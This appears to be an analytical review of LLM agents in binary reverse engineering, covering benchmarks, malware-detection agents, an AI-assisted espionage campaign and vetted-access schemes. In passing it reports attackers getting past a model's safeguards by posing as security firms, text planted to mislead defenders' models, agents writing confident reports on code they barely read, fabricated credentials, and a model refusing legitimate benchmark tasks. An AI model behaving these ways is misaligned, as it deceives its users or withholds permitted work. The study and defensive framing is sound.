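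An agent can collect evidence that a prompt about one function leaves out. It might first label `sub_401C40` "counts the commas in a string", then open the caller, find the message "malformed CSV row" and add CSV to the label. If it had instead started with the name `count_csv_fields` and then found that the caller reads a list of program options, it would have evidence against that name in its context and could drop it.

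More steps also give a model more chances to make mistakes. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) describes how agents lose focus, introduce subtle errors and produce inconsistent results when they revise decompiled code over many rounds without a clear measure of improvement. Most tests of agents therefore check what the agent has worked out about the program by the end, rather than the individual labels.

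### Nine models on two small programs

Doria and colleagues had nine models analyse RPC and Secrets, the programs that Basque and colleagues wrote for their study of human analysts. Each model used the same 61 tools to work in IDA Pro. It could decompile functions, follow references and rename things but, like the human participants, it couldn't run the program. The prompt described the challenge without suggesting a strategy. Every model analysed each program five times and wrote up its findings each time.

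Each write-up could earn one point for each of the seven checkpoints from the human study. GPT-5.1 graded the write-ups because the experiments produced 630 in total. When three people checked 200 of its grading decisions, it agreed with their consensus 94.5% of the time.

For comparison, the researchers ranked the 48 human participants on each program by points per minute. The table gives average scores out of seven.

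| Who analysed the program | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

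GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did about as well as the best people. On both programs, a formal test ruled out any of the three being more than one point worse than the top ten. One point is a single checkpoint, which even strong participants sometimes missed. The test doesn't establish that the models were better, although all three had higher averages on Secrets.

They were faster, taking about 11 minutes per program, while the top ten people averaged 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. An analyst could in principle run it without sending a sensitive file to another company, but it needs far more hardware than an ordinary workstation has.

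This does not establish parity with experts in general, because the two programs are small and several checkpoints require only the name of a standard algorithm. The programs and their source code were also public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen them, although the scoring rules and reference solutions stayed private. In the models' favour, the human ranking included people who had an LLM's help on the program in question, so some of the top ten may have had that help.

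Seventeen runs scored zero. In 12 of them, all by open-weight models, the model made no more than two useful tool calls and then wrote a full report anyway, with claims about code it had hardly looked at. Somebody who read only the report might not notice, but anyone who checked the record of tool calls would see the problem at once, which is an advantage over a label from a single prompt.

### What better code changed

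Some weak models could understand the programs but couldn't gather the code. When Doria and colleagues took away the tools and put the complete pseudocode from IDA Pro into the prompt, scores across the nine models rose by an average of 2.09 points on RPC and 0.84 on Secrets. Gemma 4, which is small enough to run on one graphics processor, went from 3.2 to 6.8 on RPC, level with the top ten people. Putting assembly in the prompt instead produced no reliable overall gain.

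In another experiment the models kept their tools, but the decompile command returned the function's original source code. This is close to a test of perfect labels, because source code includes the programmer's own names. But it also includes the original types and structure, so any benefit is an upper limit on what names alone could provide.

The average score rose by only 0.80 points on RPC and 0.58 on Secrets, and no individual model improved significantly. For weak models on small programs, finding and assembling the code seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the missing names.

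The three best models had little room to improve, and their scores barely changed, but the share of functions they opened fell from 89% to 65% on RPC and from 73% to 33% on Secrets. Readable code apparently helped them tell which functions to skip, which is also why analysts want labels. Labels written by a model would contain errors that the original source doesn't, so an agent that relied on them to skip functions could miss something important.

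### Jumping instead of returning

The strong agents and the top ten people opened about the same share of each program, but in very different ways. Doria and colleagues traced each move from one function to another and counted a jump when the two were at different depths in the program's call structure and neither called the other. They also counted how many function views were return visits. These are the medians:

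| | Agents, RPC | People, RPC | Agents, Secrets | People, Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that were jumps | 82% | 7% | 74% | 31% |
| Views that were return visits | 8% | 86% | 6% | 77% |
| Functions opened | 96% | 93% | 88% | 94% |

The researchers call the agents' approach greedy fetching. A person who opens the row reader and follows the call to `count_commas` has to keep going back to code they have already read, because human memory is limited. An agent still has the earlier pseudocode in its context, so it can go straight to new code.

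The best-performing agents never renamed a function or added a comment, even though their tools allowed it. Among human participants, choosing their own names was associated with better understanding. The agents presumably did not need names because their context served as their notes. An agent may therefore understand the program and produce a good report, but an analyst who takes over the work and opens the file in IDA Pro will still find hundreds of functions with placeholder names such as `sub_401C40`.

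Greedy fetching requires enough room in the context. To see how often a whole program would fit, the researchers decompiled 4,000 real binaries, 1,000 each from Windows system files, Windows applications, Linux system files and Linux applications, and compared the length of the pseudocode with the models' context limits. For models that can take at least a million tokens, 1.9% of Linux system binaries and 39.1% of Windows applications were too large. For the smallest models in the study, 66.6% of Windows applications were too large. Assembly took up about twice as much space as pseudocode.

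These figures measure only length. A program that fits in a model's context might still be too complicated for it, and an agent can analyse a program that doesn't fit by choosing what to read. On RPC and Secrets, the models with the largest contexts never used more than 6% of the space. For larger programs, Doria and colleagues argue that agents will need to choose more carefully what to read and to keep lasting notes. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an experimental feature of this kind in Codex, the company's coding agent. The model keeps notes when its context fills up and can search its earlier messages and tool outputs.

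### SRE-Bench's private programs

SRE-Bench, the private benchmark from *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, tests agents on programs nearly 40 times as long as RPC and Secrets. Reverse-engineering experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing its 19 programs in C, C++, Rust and Go, averaging about 16,900 lines each. None is based on a public project.

The researchers built each program in several ways, for example with and without optimisation, to produce 262 binaries. Each binary has six tasks that a program can grade automatically, for a total of 1,572. The tasks depend on the kind of software:

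- **Network protocols:** write a client that can communicate with the program's server.
- **File formats:** write a decoder for archives, given only the program that creates them.
- **Games:** trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play.
- **Malware:** remove the effects of a harmless simulated infection without damaging the user's other data.
- **Firmware:** gain increasing control of a simulated device.

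None of the tasks requires the agent to name a function. A decoder, for instance, has to reproduce the original files exactly, regardless of what the agent calls the functions it studied. The benchmark counts a binary as fully solved only if the agent completes all six tasks.

### Two settings, two sets of scores

The headline results come from two different tests. In the public setting, eight models ran in the same simple agent software with any misuse safeguards switched on. Each run was limited to 500 steps and six hours. In the unconstrained setting, OpenAI and Anthropic models ran in their own companies' agent software with safeguards off and no cost limit, and most had four attempts at each binary.

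The unconstrained results give pass@1, the share of single attempts that solve everything, and pass@4, the share of binaries solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Model | Public: fully solved, of those graded | Unconstrained: pass@1 | Unconstrained: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 149 of 181 (82.3%) | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 of 254 (31.5%) | 55.8% | 68.7% |
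| Claude Mythos 5.1 | not tested | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 of 223 (26.9%) | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 of 256 (12.5%) | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 262 (3.8%) | not tested | not tested |

The other three public models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2, fully solved no more than two binaries each.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score was 24 points higher in the unconstrained setting. The budget, the agent software and the safeguards all changed at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Within the unconstrained tests, raising Sol's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its pass@1 from 5.8% to 55.8%.

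Astra frequently refused tasks on safety grounds, and its public score of 82.3% excludes those binaries. None of the game or firmware runs produced a countable result, so the score covers only protocols, file formats and malware. Games were difficult for other models. GPT-5.6 Sol completed three or four of the six tasks on a typical game but never all six. Even in the unconstrained setting, Astra solved the game written in Rust in only 36% of attempts.

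Vals AI's *SRE Bench*, a public leaderboard for the benchmark, counts every binary without a result as zero. Under that rule, Astra's 149 solved binaries would give it 56.9%. The higher figure better reflects the model's ability when it returns a result, while 56.9% better reflects what a customer would have received.

OpenAI reports the same 88.0% and 99.2% for Astra, and 55.9% for Sol on a single attempt. Its comparison table lists Claude Opus 5 at 12.5%, which matches that model's score in the public setting, so the row compares an unconstrained model with a constrained one. The newer Claude Opus 5.5, which ran without constraints, came within six points of Astra.

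The malware tasks give credit only if the clean-up tool removes the harmful files, preserves the harmless ones and stops the behaviour from returning. Adding one sentence to the instructions to explain this raised Claude Opus 5.5's pass@1 from 76.3% to 82.1%, so some of its earlier failures apparently came from misunderstanding the task rather than the program.

### What makes a binary hard for an agent

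The researchers built the same programs in different ways, so they could measure the effect of each change. Optimisation made almost no difference to the four strongest public models (Astra, Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5), but it lowered weaker models' scores by 17% to 41%. Static linking also had little effect on the strongest four, even though it copies library code into the program and so gives an analyst more functions to sort through.

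Stripping had a larger effect, cutting the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71% and those of Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 by 10% to 15%. Astra's score was almost unchanged, averaging 5.39 tasks out of six with one kind of binary and 5.36 with the other.

Stripping reduced most models' performance more than optimisation did, which suggests that many agents rely on names. Stripping removes the names but leaves the instructions unchanged, while optimisation rearranges the instructions. An agent that understood a program mainly by following its instructions should therefore perform worse after optimisation than after stripping.

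During development, one program still contained the internal name of a hidden behaviour as readable text. An agent searched the text strings, found the name and located the trigger without analysing how the program worked. The researchers removed the text and added a check for similar leaks.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because stripping can also make it harder for a decompiler to find where functions begin and end. Using names when they are available is also sensible, since names save an agent from reading thousands of lines to find the right place.

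A Columbia DAPLab summary of the project, written before Astra's results, cites the models' insensitivity to optimisation and linking to suggest that they match patterns more than they reason about what the code means. But optimisation doesn't change what a program does, so a model that followed the meaning perfectly would also be insensitive to it. The loss from stripping is much better evidence of pattern matching, but it doesn't apply to Astra.

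The models differed most on deliberately protected programs. The researchers' protections don't change what a program does but make it harder to inspect, for example by encrypting the code. With the build otherwise unchanged, Sol's average fell from 4.69 tasks to 2.50, and Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra's fell by only 0.10, but its cost per point was 1.5 times as high as on unprotected binaries. For the other models that scored at all, cost per point was 3.4 to 35 times as high. According to Vals AI, the most expensive runs were mostly attempts on protected programs that the agent failed to analyse.

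The researchers also tested the effect of contamination. They gave Sol and GPT-5.5 three compression programs, each built in the same eight ways without protection:

| Program | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 to $1.60 |
| Public program with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 to $2.78 |
| New, full-sized SRE-Bench program | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 to $31.45 |

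The altered public program was about as easy as the tiny new one, probably because most of its source code was in both models' training data. The two models performed differently only on the program that was both large and unfamiliar. The three programs also compress data differently, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that labelling tests based on well-known open-source projects may overstate how well models label unfamiliar code.

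### Which attempt is right

Astra's pass@4 of 99.2% means that a correct solution was almost always among its four attempts. It doesn't mean that a user would have known which one it was. In the unconstrained tests, Astra's attempts at the 262 binaries turned out as follows:

| Fully correct attempts out of four | Binaries |
|---|---|
| 4 | 191 |
| 3 | 33 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 0 | 2 |

These add up to 922 correct attempts out of 1,048, which gives the 88.0% success rate for a single attempt. At least one attempt was correct for 260 of the 262 binaries, which gives the 99.2%. Picking one of the four attempts at random would still give 88.0% on average. Gaining the 11 points between the two figures requires recognising a correct solution, and in the benchmark only the private grader could do that.

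Choosing among attempts matters for the 69 binaries with both correct and incorrect attempts. Picking the answer most attempts agree on would help where three out of four were right, but for 13 binaries only one attempt was correct. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* proposes that future tests make the agent choose one of its own submissions before grading. None of the published runs did this.

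Some answers are easier to check than others. If a decoder turns an archive back into readable documents, it is probably right, and the user can see that without a private grader. A malware clean-up tool is harder to judge because the user may not know what it missed. A function label is harder still because an analyst can't run it and has to go back to the code.

### Why smaller tests differ

Two other benchmarks from 2026 give quite different impressions of what agents can do, mainly because their programs are small. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 432 challenges built from 48 encryption algorithms. In each challenge, an agent could earn 25 points each for naming the algorithm, recovering the key, rewriting the program's encryption in Python and finding the input that the program accepts.

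GPT-5.4 did best of the agents, with a score of 64 out of 100, counting the best of three attempts at each challenge. A team of three human experts scored 92. The real gap is probably wider, because the experts worked only on the 48 hardest binaries, while GPT-5.4's average includes the easier ones. But each agent was limited to 30 steps, while the experts had two hours per challenge and could look things up online.

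Optimisation lowered scores in CREBench but did not lower the strongest models' scores in SRE-Bench. These results don't necessarily conflict, because CREBench tested older models and optimisation also lowered weaker models' scores in SRE-Bench. Hiding an algorithm's characteristic constants lowered CREBench scores further, mostly by making the algorithm harder to name.

When a model couldn't identify the exact cipher, it tended to name a famous one. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly answered AES 306 times, often for several less common ciphers with a similar structure. "Encrypts a block with AES" is a more useful label than "encrypts a block" when it's correct, but an analyst who trusted it wrongly would look for the wrong weaknesses.

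*CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) used even smaller programs. Its tasks are crackmes, exercises in which the solver has to work out what input a program will accept. The 12 main tasks have 17 to 54 lines of source code, and each agent had five minutes and three submissions. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 solved five. GPT-5.5 fully solved just 3.8% of SRE-Bench, so success on tiny programs is weak evidence of success on large ones.

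The same three models solved three, two and one, respectively, of eight crackmes taken from the internet. Solutions to such exercises are often online, but their possible presence in the training data didn't guarantee success. These programs were more complicated than the researchers' own, and the five-minute limit may have been too short.

David and Gervais scored the agents only on whether the program accepted their answer, ignoring their explanations because a plausible one can hide a misread condition. They tested key generators on hidden usernames, since a generator may work for the one username an agent has tried and fail for all others. No model recovered from a wrong first submission, even though each had two more attempts.

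### Understanding a program without recovering its names

In naming tests, models' function names still share few words with the original programmers' names, and the best scores for models from late 2025 were around 0.3 out of 1. Yet agents released only months later can write a working decoder for an unfamiliar file format. These results are compatible because naming tests measure word overlap with the original names, and a decoder can work without that overlap.

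Suppose an agent has to reproduce the behaviour of `count_commas`. It reads the loop, writes a function that counts the 0x2C bytes before the first zero byte, and names it `tally_delimiters`. The new function gives the right answer for every string, so it passes any test of behaviour, but its name gets a token F1 of zero. An agent that recognised the function from a public project could produce the exact name without working out what the loop does.

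*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* points out that in earlier benchmarks an agent may work out a program's behaviour, or find a flaw in it, without recovering the original names, types or source code.

In naming tests, models also usually see one function, sometimes with a few details about its calls, whereas an agent can search the whole program. A 2026 agent might therefore score better on names too, especially when a calling function contains a message with the right word. None of these studies measured both abilities in the same agent on the same program, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

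An agent that solves a program might still label its functions wrongly. The SRE-Bench programs contain a lot of code unrelated to the six tasks, and an agent can get full marks even if it misunderstands that code or never opens it. When Doria and colleagues supplied the source code, the best agents understood Secrets after reading a third of its functions. They didn't need to know what the other functions did, but an analyst who asked them to label every function would need to know that too.

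## Defensive uses, offensive uses and control of access

Suppose an agent examines a router's firmware and labels one function "copies each field of a CSV row into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length". The manufacturer can use that label to fix the flaw, and a hospital that owns the router can isolate it until the fix arrives. An attacker can use the same label to choose a target. Security researchers call this ability dual-use because the analysis is the same for defenders and attackers.

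There is much more evidence about defensive uses than offensive uses. Defenders publish test results, while most of what is known about attackers comes from the companies and agencies that detected them.

### Deciding whether a file is malicious

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, published in August 2025, describes Project Ire, an agent that reverse engineers a file without any information about its origin and decides whether it is malicious. It first identifies the file type and the parts worth examining. It then uses angr and Ghidra to build a control-flow graph, and summarises the important functions one by one. The agent records each finding in a log called the chain of evidence, which a human analyst can read. A separate validator compares the claims in the final report with that log and with statements written by malware experts.

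Microsoft tested Ire on two sets of files. In the table, precision is the share of flagged files that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that Ire flagged.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 hard files | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

Drivers are programs that let Windows control hardware. The malicious ones came from a public database of drivers that attackers use, and the harmless ones from Windows Update, so the language models' training data may have included some of them. The hard files were newer than that training data, and none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify them. Recall could have fallen because the files were harder to classify, because the models hadn't been trained on them, or for both reasons.

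The published rates imply that about 55% of the hard files were malicious. Of 4,000 such files, Ire would have flagged about 580 malicious ones and 70 harmless ones, and passed about 1,640 malicious ones and 1,710 harmless ones. A "malicious" verdict was therefore strong evidence of malware, but roughly half of the files that Ire passed were also malware.

Precision also depends on how common malware is. If only 100 of 10,000 files were malicious and Ire had the same detection and false-positive rates as on the drivers, it would flag 83 malicious files and 198 harmless ones. Fewer than a third of the flagged files would then be malicious.

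The labels for individual functions in Ire's reports show how a verdict can go beyond the code. Ire named one function `HttpGetRequestAndResponse_174a4` and described how it requests data from a web address, which an analyst can check against the code. The report adds that attackers could use the function to control the malware or steal data, but that is also true of the download code in an ordinary program. A function that redirects another process to different code was stronger evidence that the file was malicious.

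In a second file, designed to disable antivirus software, Ire labelled one function as a possible defence against debuggers. The function checks a stored value and can trigger two software interrupts, 0x29 and 0x3. Ordinary Windows programs use interrupt 0x29 to stop at once when they detect corrupted memory, so the function may well have been standard compiler code. The validator marked the claim as unsupported, and Microsoft later changed its decompiler rules to fix the problem. The verdict on the file was still correct, because other functions clearly searched for antivirus programs and shut them down. Microsoft published error rates for whole files but not for function labels, so it is unclear how often the validator misses such mistakes.

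People also make mistakes in this work. Help Net Security's *Project Ire* quotes Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, as saying that the agent had several times contradicted a human expert and been right. Without a count of the times the expert was right, his account doesn't show which is more reliable.

Cost limits how much code a service can give a model when it analyses very large numbers of files. VirusTotal (2025), a Google service that checks files for malware, found that full decompilation of programs for Apple computers often exceeded the model's context and was too slow and expensive. It instead gives Google's Gemini selected information from each program, including text strings, imported function names and summaries of selected functions. This makes large-scale analysis affordable, but Gemini cannot detect malicious behaviour in a function left out of the selection.

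### Inspecting a supplier's software

A company that buys closed software may want to check it for backdoors, which are hidden ways to gain access. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing BinaryAudit*, tested whether agents could find backdoors in binaries without the source code. The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 49% of the tasks. At that success rate, a report of "no backdoor found" would have given a buyer little reassurance, though much stronger models have appeared since.

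A buyer who does find a flaw may be unable to repair it. FOSS Force's *AI Is Open Source's Big Moment* (2026), an opinion piece by a co-creator of a project that keeps Linux source code available, argues that better binary analysis favours open-source software because users of closed programs will learn about more vulnerabilities that they cannot fix. This argument is largely right, although such users can still disconnect a device, block the traffic that reaches the flaw or press the supplier for a patch. Attackers, however, can use the flaw as soon as they understand it.

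Intezer, a company that sells malware analysis, tried to rebuild whole programs from the shipped versions and the vendors' documentation. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the company's researchers used agents to write new source code for the messaging program Slack, Apple's file manager Finder and TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor linked to the Turla hacking group.

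The results for the backdoor are the most detailed. GPT-5.6 Sol directed the work with help from the open-weight model Kimi K3, and the agents wrote about 3,100 lines of source code. The compiled version had 1,072 functions, compared with 1,041 in the original. BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of binaries, matched 1,034 of the original functions and rated the two programs 92.8% similar.

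That score probably overstates the agents' skill. About a thousand functions in 3,100 lines would average only three lines each, so many of them presumably came from standard code that the compiler adds to any such program. Those functions would match closely without any reverse engineering if Intezer used a similar compiler.

The researchers describe the score as "a statement about shape". They checked behaviour separately by comparing each function with its original in a readable intermediate form. This check is useful, but Liu and colleagues found that recovered functions can pass their tests and still behave differently on new inputs.

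For Slack, the agents worked from minified code, which is program text with shortened names and no layout. It keeps more of the original structure than machine code does. Most of the client's 500,000 functions belong to outside libraries, which Claude helped identify. Slack's server software never reaches the user's computer, so the agents had to write a substitute based on the documentation and the messages that the real program exchanges with its server. The rebuilt version ran well enough for the researchers to add a text-completion feature. The rebuilt Finder still has gaps, for example in how it handles files stored only online.

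Intezer chose the three programs itself, sells products for this kind of analysis, and did not publish how long the work took or what it cost. Its results show that agents can sometimes reconstruct a substantial program, but not how often.

### What reports of attacks show

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of attackers using a model. In September 2025 the company detected a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, using its coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Outside experts disagreed about how autonomous the campaign was, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese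 hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*.

Claude also gave the attackers credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the obstacle may now be smaller.

The campaign provides little evidence about stripped binaries. Anthropic's report mentions "binary analysis suites" once, in a list of standard tools available to the attackers. It describes no case in which Claude labelled a stripped function or found a flaw by reading one, and its examples concern networks, web services and databases. The false credentials show that hallucination affects attackers too, but not how often a model mislabels compiled code.

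On 3 November 2026 the chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that software makers were discovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

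The NCSC attributes the rise to attack software that directs AI agents, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people without such tools, but noisy and therefore easy to detect. The agency gives a forgotten key and an unprotected interface as examples of what the agents might find, and finding either may require no reverse engineering.

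So neither account is evidence that better labels for compiled code have caused more attacks. They don't rule it out either, because an attacker could study a program on a private computer for weeks without a model company or security agency seeing anything. If such work led to an intrusion, investigators might see only the flaw the attacker used, not how the attacker found it.

### Checking the user instead of the request

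A model company cannot easily tell defensive from offensive use by looking at the request. A customer, a malware analyst or an intruder might reasonably ask, "What does this function do, and does it check the length of its input?" OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme therefore takes account of who is asking.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI's cyber defence programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership scheme for organisations. OpenAI then expanded it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer legitimate security requests and adds capabilities for binary reverse engineering. Approved users can use it to examine compiled programs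 for vulnerabilities or signs of malware without the source code. OpenAI limited the initial release to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers in the programme's highest tiers.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access:

| Access | Intended users | Effect on security work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The general public | Standard safeguards apply |
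| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Fewer refusals for tasks such as malware analysis and binary reverse engineering |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group of defenders, including those who protect critical infrastructure | Fewest refusals, for authorised work such as testing whether an attack would succeed |

OpenAI says its safeguards still block users with trusted access from using its models to steal credentials, hide in or stay on a victim's system, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems. It also requires stronger account security from these users, because anyone who stole an account would gain its owner's permissions. GPT-5.5-Cyber differs from GPT-5.5 mainly in being more permissive, and OpenAI did not expect it to be much more capable.

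The best argument for this approach is that refusing the same requests from everyone would hurt the people who defend software. For example, GPT-6 Astra often refused SRE-Bench tasks when its misuse safeguards were on, although experts had written the programs as test exercises. Verification lets a company help a malware analyst while keeping stricter limits for unverified users, and it leaves a record if somebody abuses that access. It also addresses a weakness that attackers exploited in the 2025 espionage campaign, when they got Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms.

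But checking someone's identity doesn't establish that they are allowed to examine a particular system. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined to try a known attack on a live website, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared to do so. Both responses may be sensible if only authorised testers can use the second model. The safeguard then depends on vetting and monitoring, because a web address alone doesn't show who owns the site.

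Monitoring also creates a problem for some honest users. OpenAI may limit use of its more permissive models when it keeps no record of the conversation, because misuse is then harder to notice. An analyst working on a client's confidential firmware may need a service that keeps no record. Running an open-weight model on the analyst's own computer avoids this problem, but an attacker can run the same model just as privately.

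Open-weight models are the main limit on vetting. Anyone can use Kimi K3 without applying for permission, and it matched the best human analysts on the two small programs in the study by Doria and colleagues. Connecting an agent to a decompiler is also becoming routine. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes free software that links coding agents to Ghidra and IDA Pro. Attackers and defenders can both download it. It has more than 200,000 stars on GitHub, which indicate interest but don't show how many people use it.

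With its safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench's programs in a single attempt. Those programs are much larger than the ones in Kimi K3's test, so Kimi K3's result doesn't show that open models equal GPT-6 Astra. Restricting the strongest models may therefore delay some attackers who want to analyse large or protected programs. The delay lasts only until an open model reaches a similar level, and defenders benefit only if they use the time to find and fix flaws. For simpler programs, vetting already offers little protection.

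### When difficulty was part of the protection

Mandel, Grimmelmann and colleagues (2026) argue that the law relied on reverse engineering being difficult. Trade secret law may be an example. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, reverse engineering a product is a lawful way to learn a secret it contains. A software company could still sell a program containing a valuable method because few competitors would spend months recovering it. If an agent can recover the method in an afternoon, the company keeps the same legal rights but has much less practical protection.

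There is good evidence that reverse engineering now takes less time and effort. In the study by Doria and colleagues, the best agents were several times faster than the best people. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 453*, reports on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing software, some of it thousands of lines long. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes people using coding agents to control devices in their homes, which programmers could always reverse engineer but rarely found worth the effort.

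Some legal protections did not depend on that effort. The EU's 2009 Software Directive allows people to decompile a program without the owner's permission, mainly to make other software work with it. They cannot use what they learn to make a program that is substantially similar in its expression. A company that sold a close copy of Slack would still risk a copyright claim, however cheaply an agent had produced it. But enforcement could become harder if thousands of people can do work that once required a specialist, or if agents rewrite programs so thoroughly that a court cannot easily recognise the copy.

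Software companies can also make reverse engineering expensive again. They can keep valuable code on their own servers, as Slack does with part of its product, or use obfuscation, as Intezer recommends. *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering, or at least trying to*, by the security firm Quarkslab, describes obfuscation as a way to multiply an attacker's costs, not as security. An attacker will eventually recover the secrets of a program that contains everything needed to reveal them. In SRE-Bench, protection raised costs far less for Astra, the strongest model, than for the others.

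The argument is most convincing for trade secrets in programs that customers can download, and weaker where the law explicitly limits copying. It doesn't justify tighter legal restrictions on reverse engineering, because customers who inspect a supplier's firmware would probably obey them, while somebody planning a break-in would have little reason to. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* notes that the rules vary greatly between countries, but its review found no decompilation study that systematically examined the legal or ethical implications.

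### Who pays for a wrong label

A wrong label usually harms a defender more than an attacker. Suppose a program contains ten flaws and a model has an independent, even chance of finding each one. An attacker who needs only one flaw has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one, while a defender who wants to find all ten has about a one in a thousand chance. If the model labels an unsafe function "copies a field safely", the attacker loses one of ten opportunities, but the defender may leave the flaw in place for years.

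The attacker's and defender's chances of finding a given flaw are unlikely to be independent. If both use the same model, it may well miss the same flaws for both, so the attacker would also fail to find the flaws the defender missed. This reduces the defender's disadvantage only until the attacker tries a different model or reads the function without one.

Attackers can also check some labels more easily than defenders can. An attacker who thinks a function contains a flaw can often test this on their own copy of the program, and a failed test does them little harm. Microsoft points out that malware classification has no comparable automatic check, so defenders often rely on an expert's judgement as the final evidence. Malware authors can also deliberately cause wrong labels by planting misleading text for the defender's model to read.

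False alarms waste defenders' time too, as they did for the participants in Basque and colleagues' study who pursued invented vulnerabilities. When a service checks millions of files, even a small false-alarm rate can create more work than its analysts can handle, or cause the service to block software that people need.

Attackers lose some of this advantage once they enter a network, where a false password can waste their time and trigger an alert. The NCSC also says that current attack tools are easy to detect. But the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. An attacker may accept an agent that works once in ten attempts, but a hospital can't let an agent disconnect nine healthy machines to stop one infected one.
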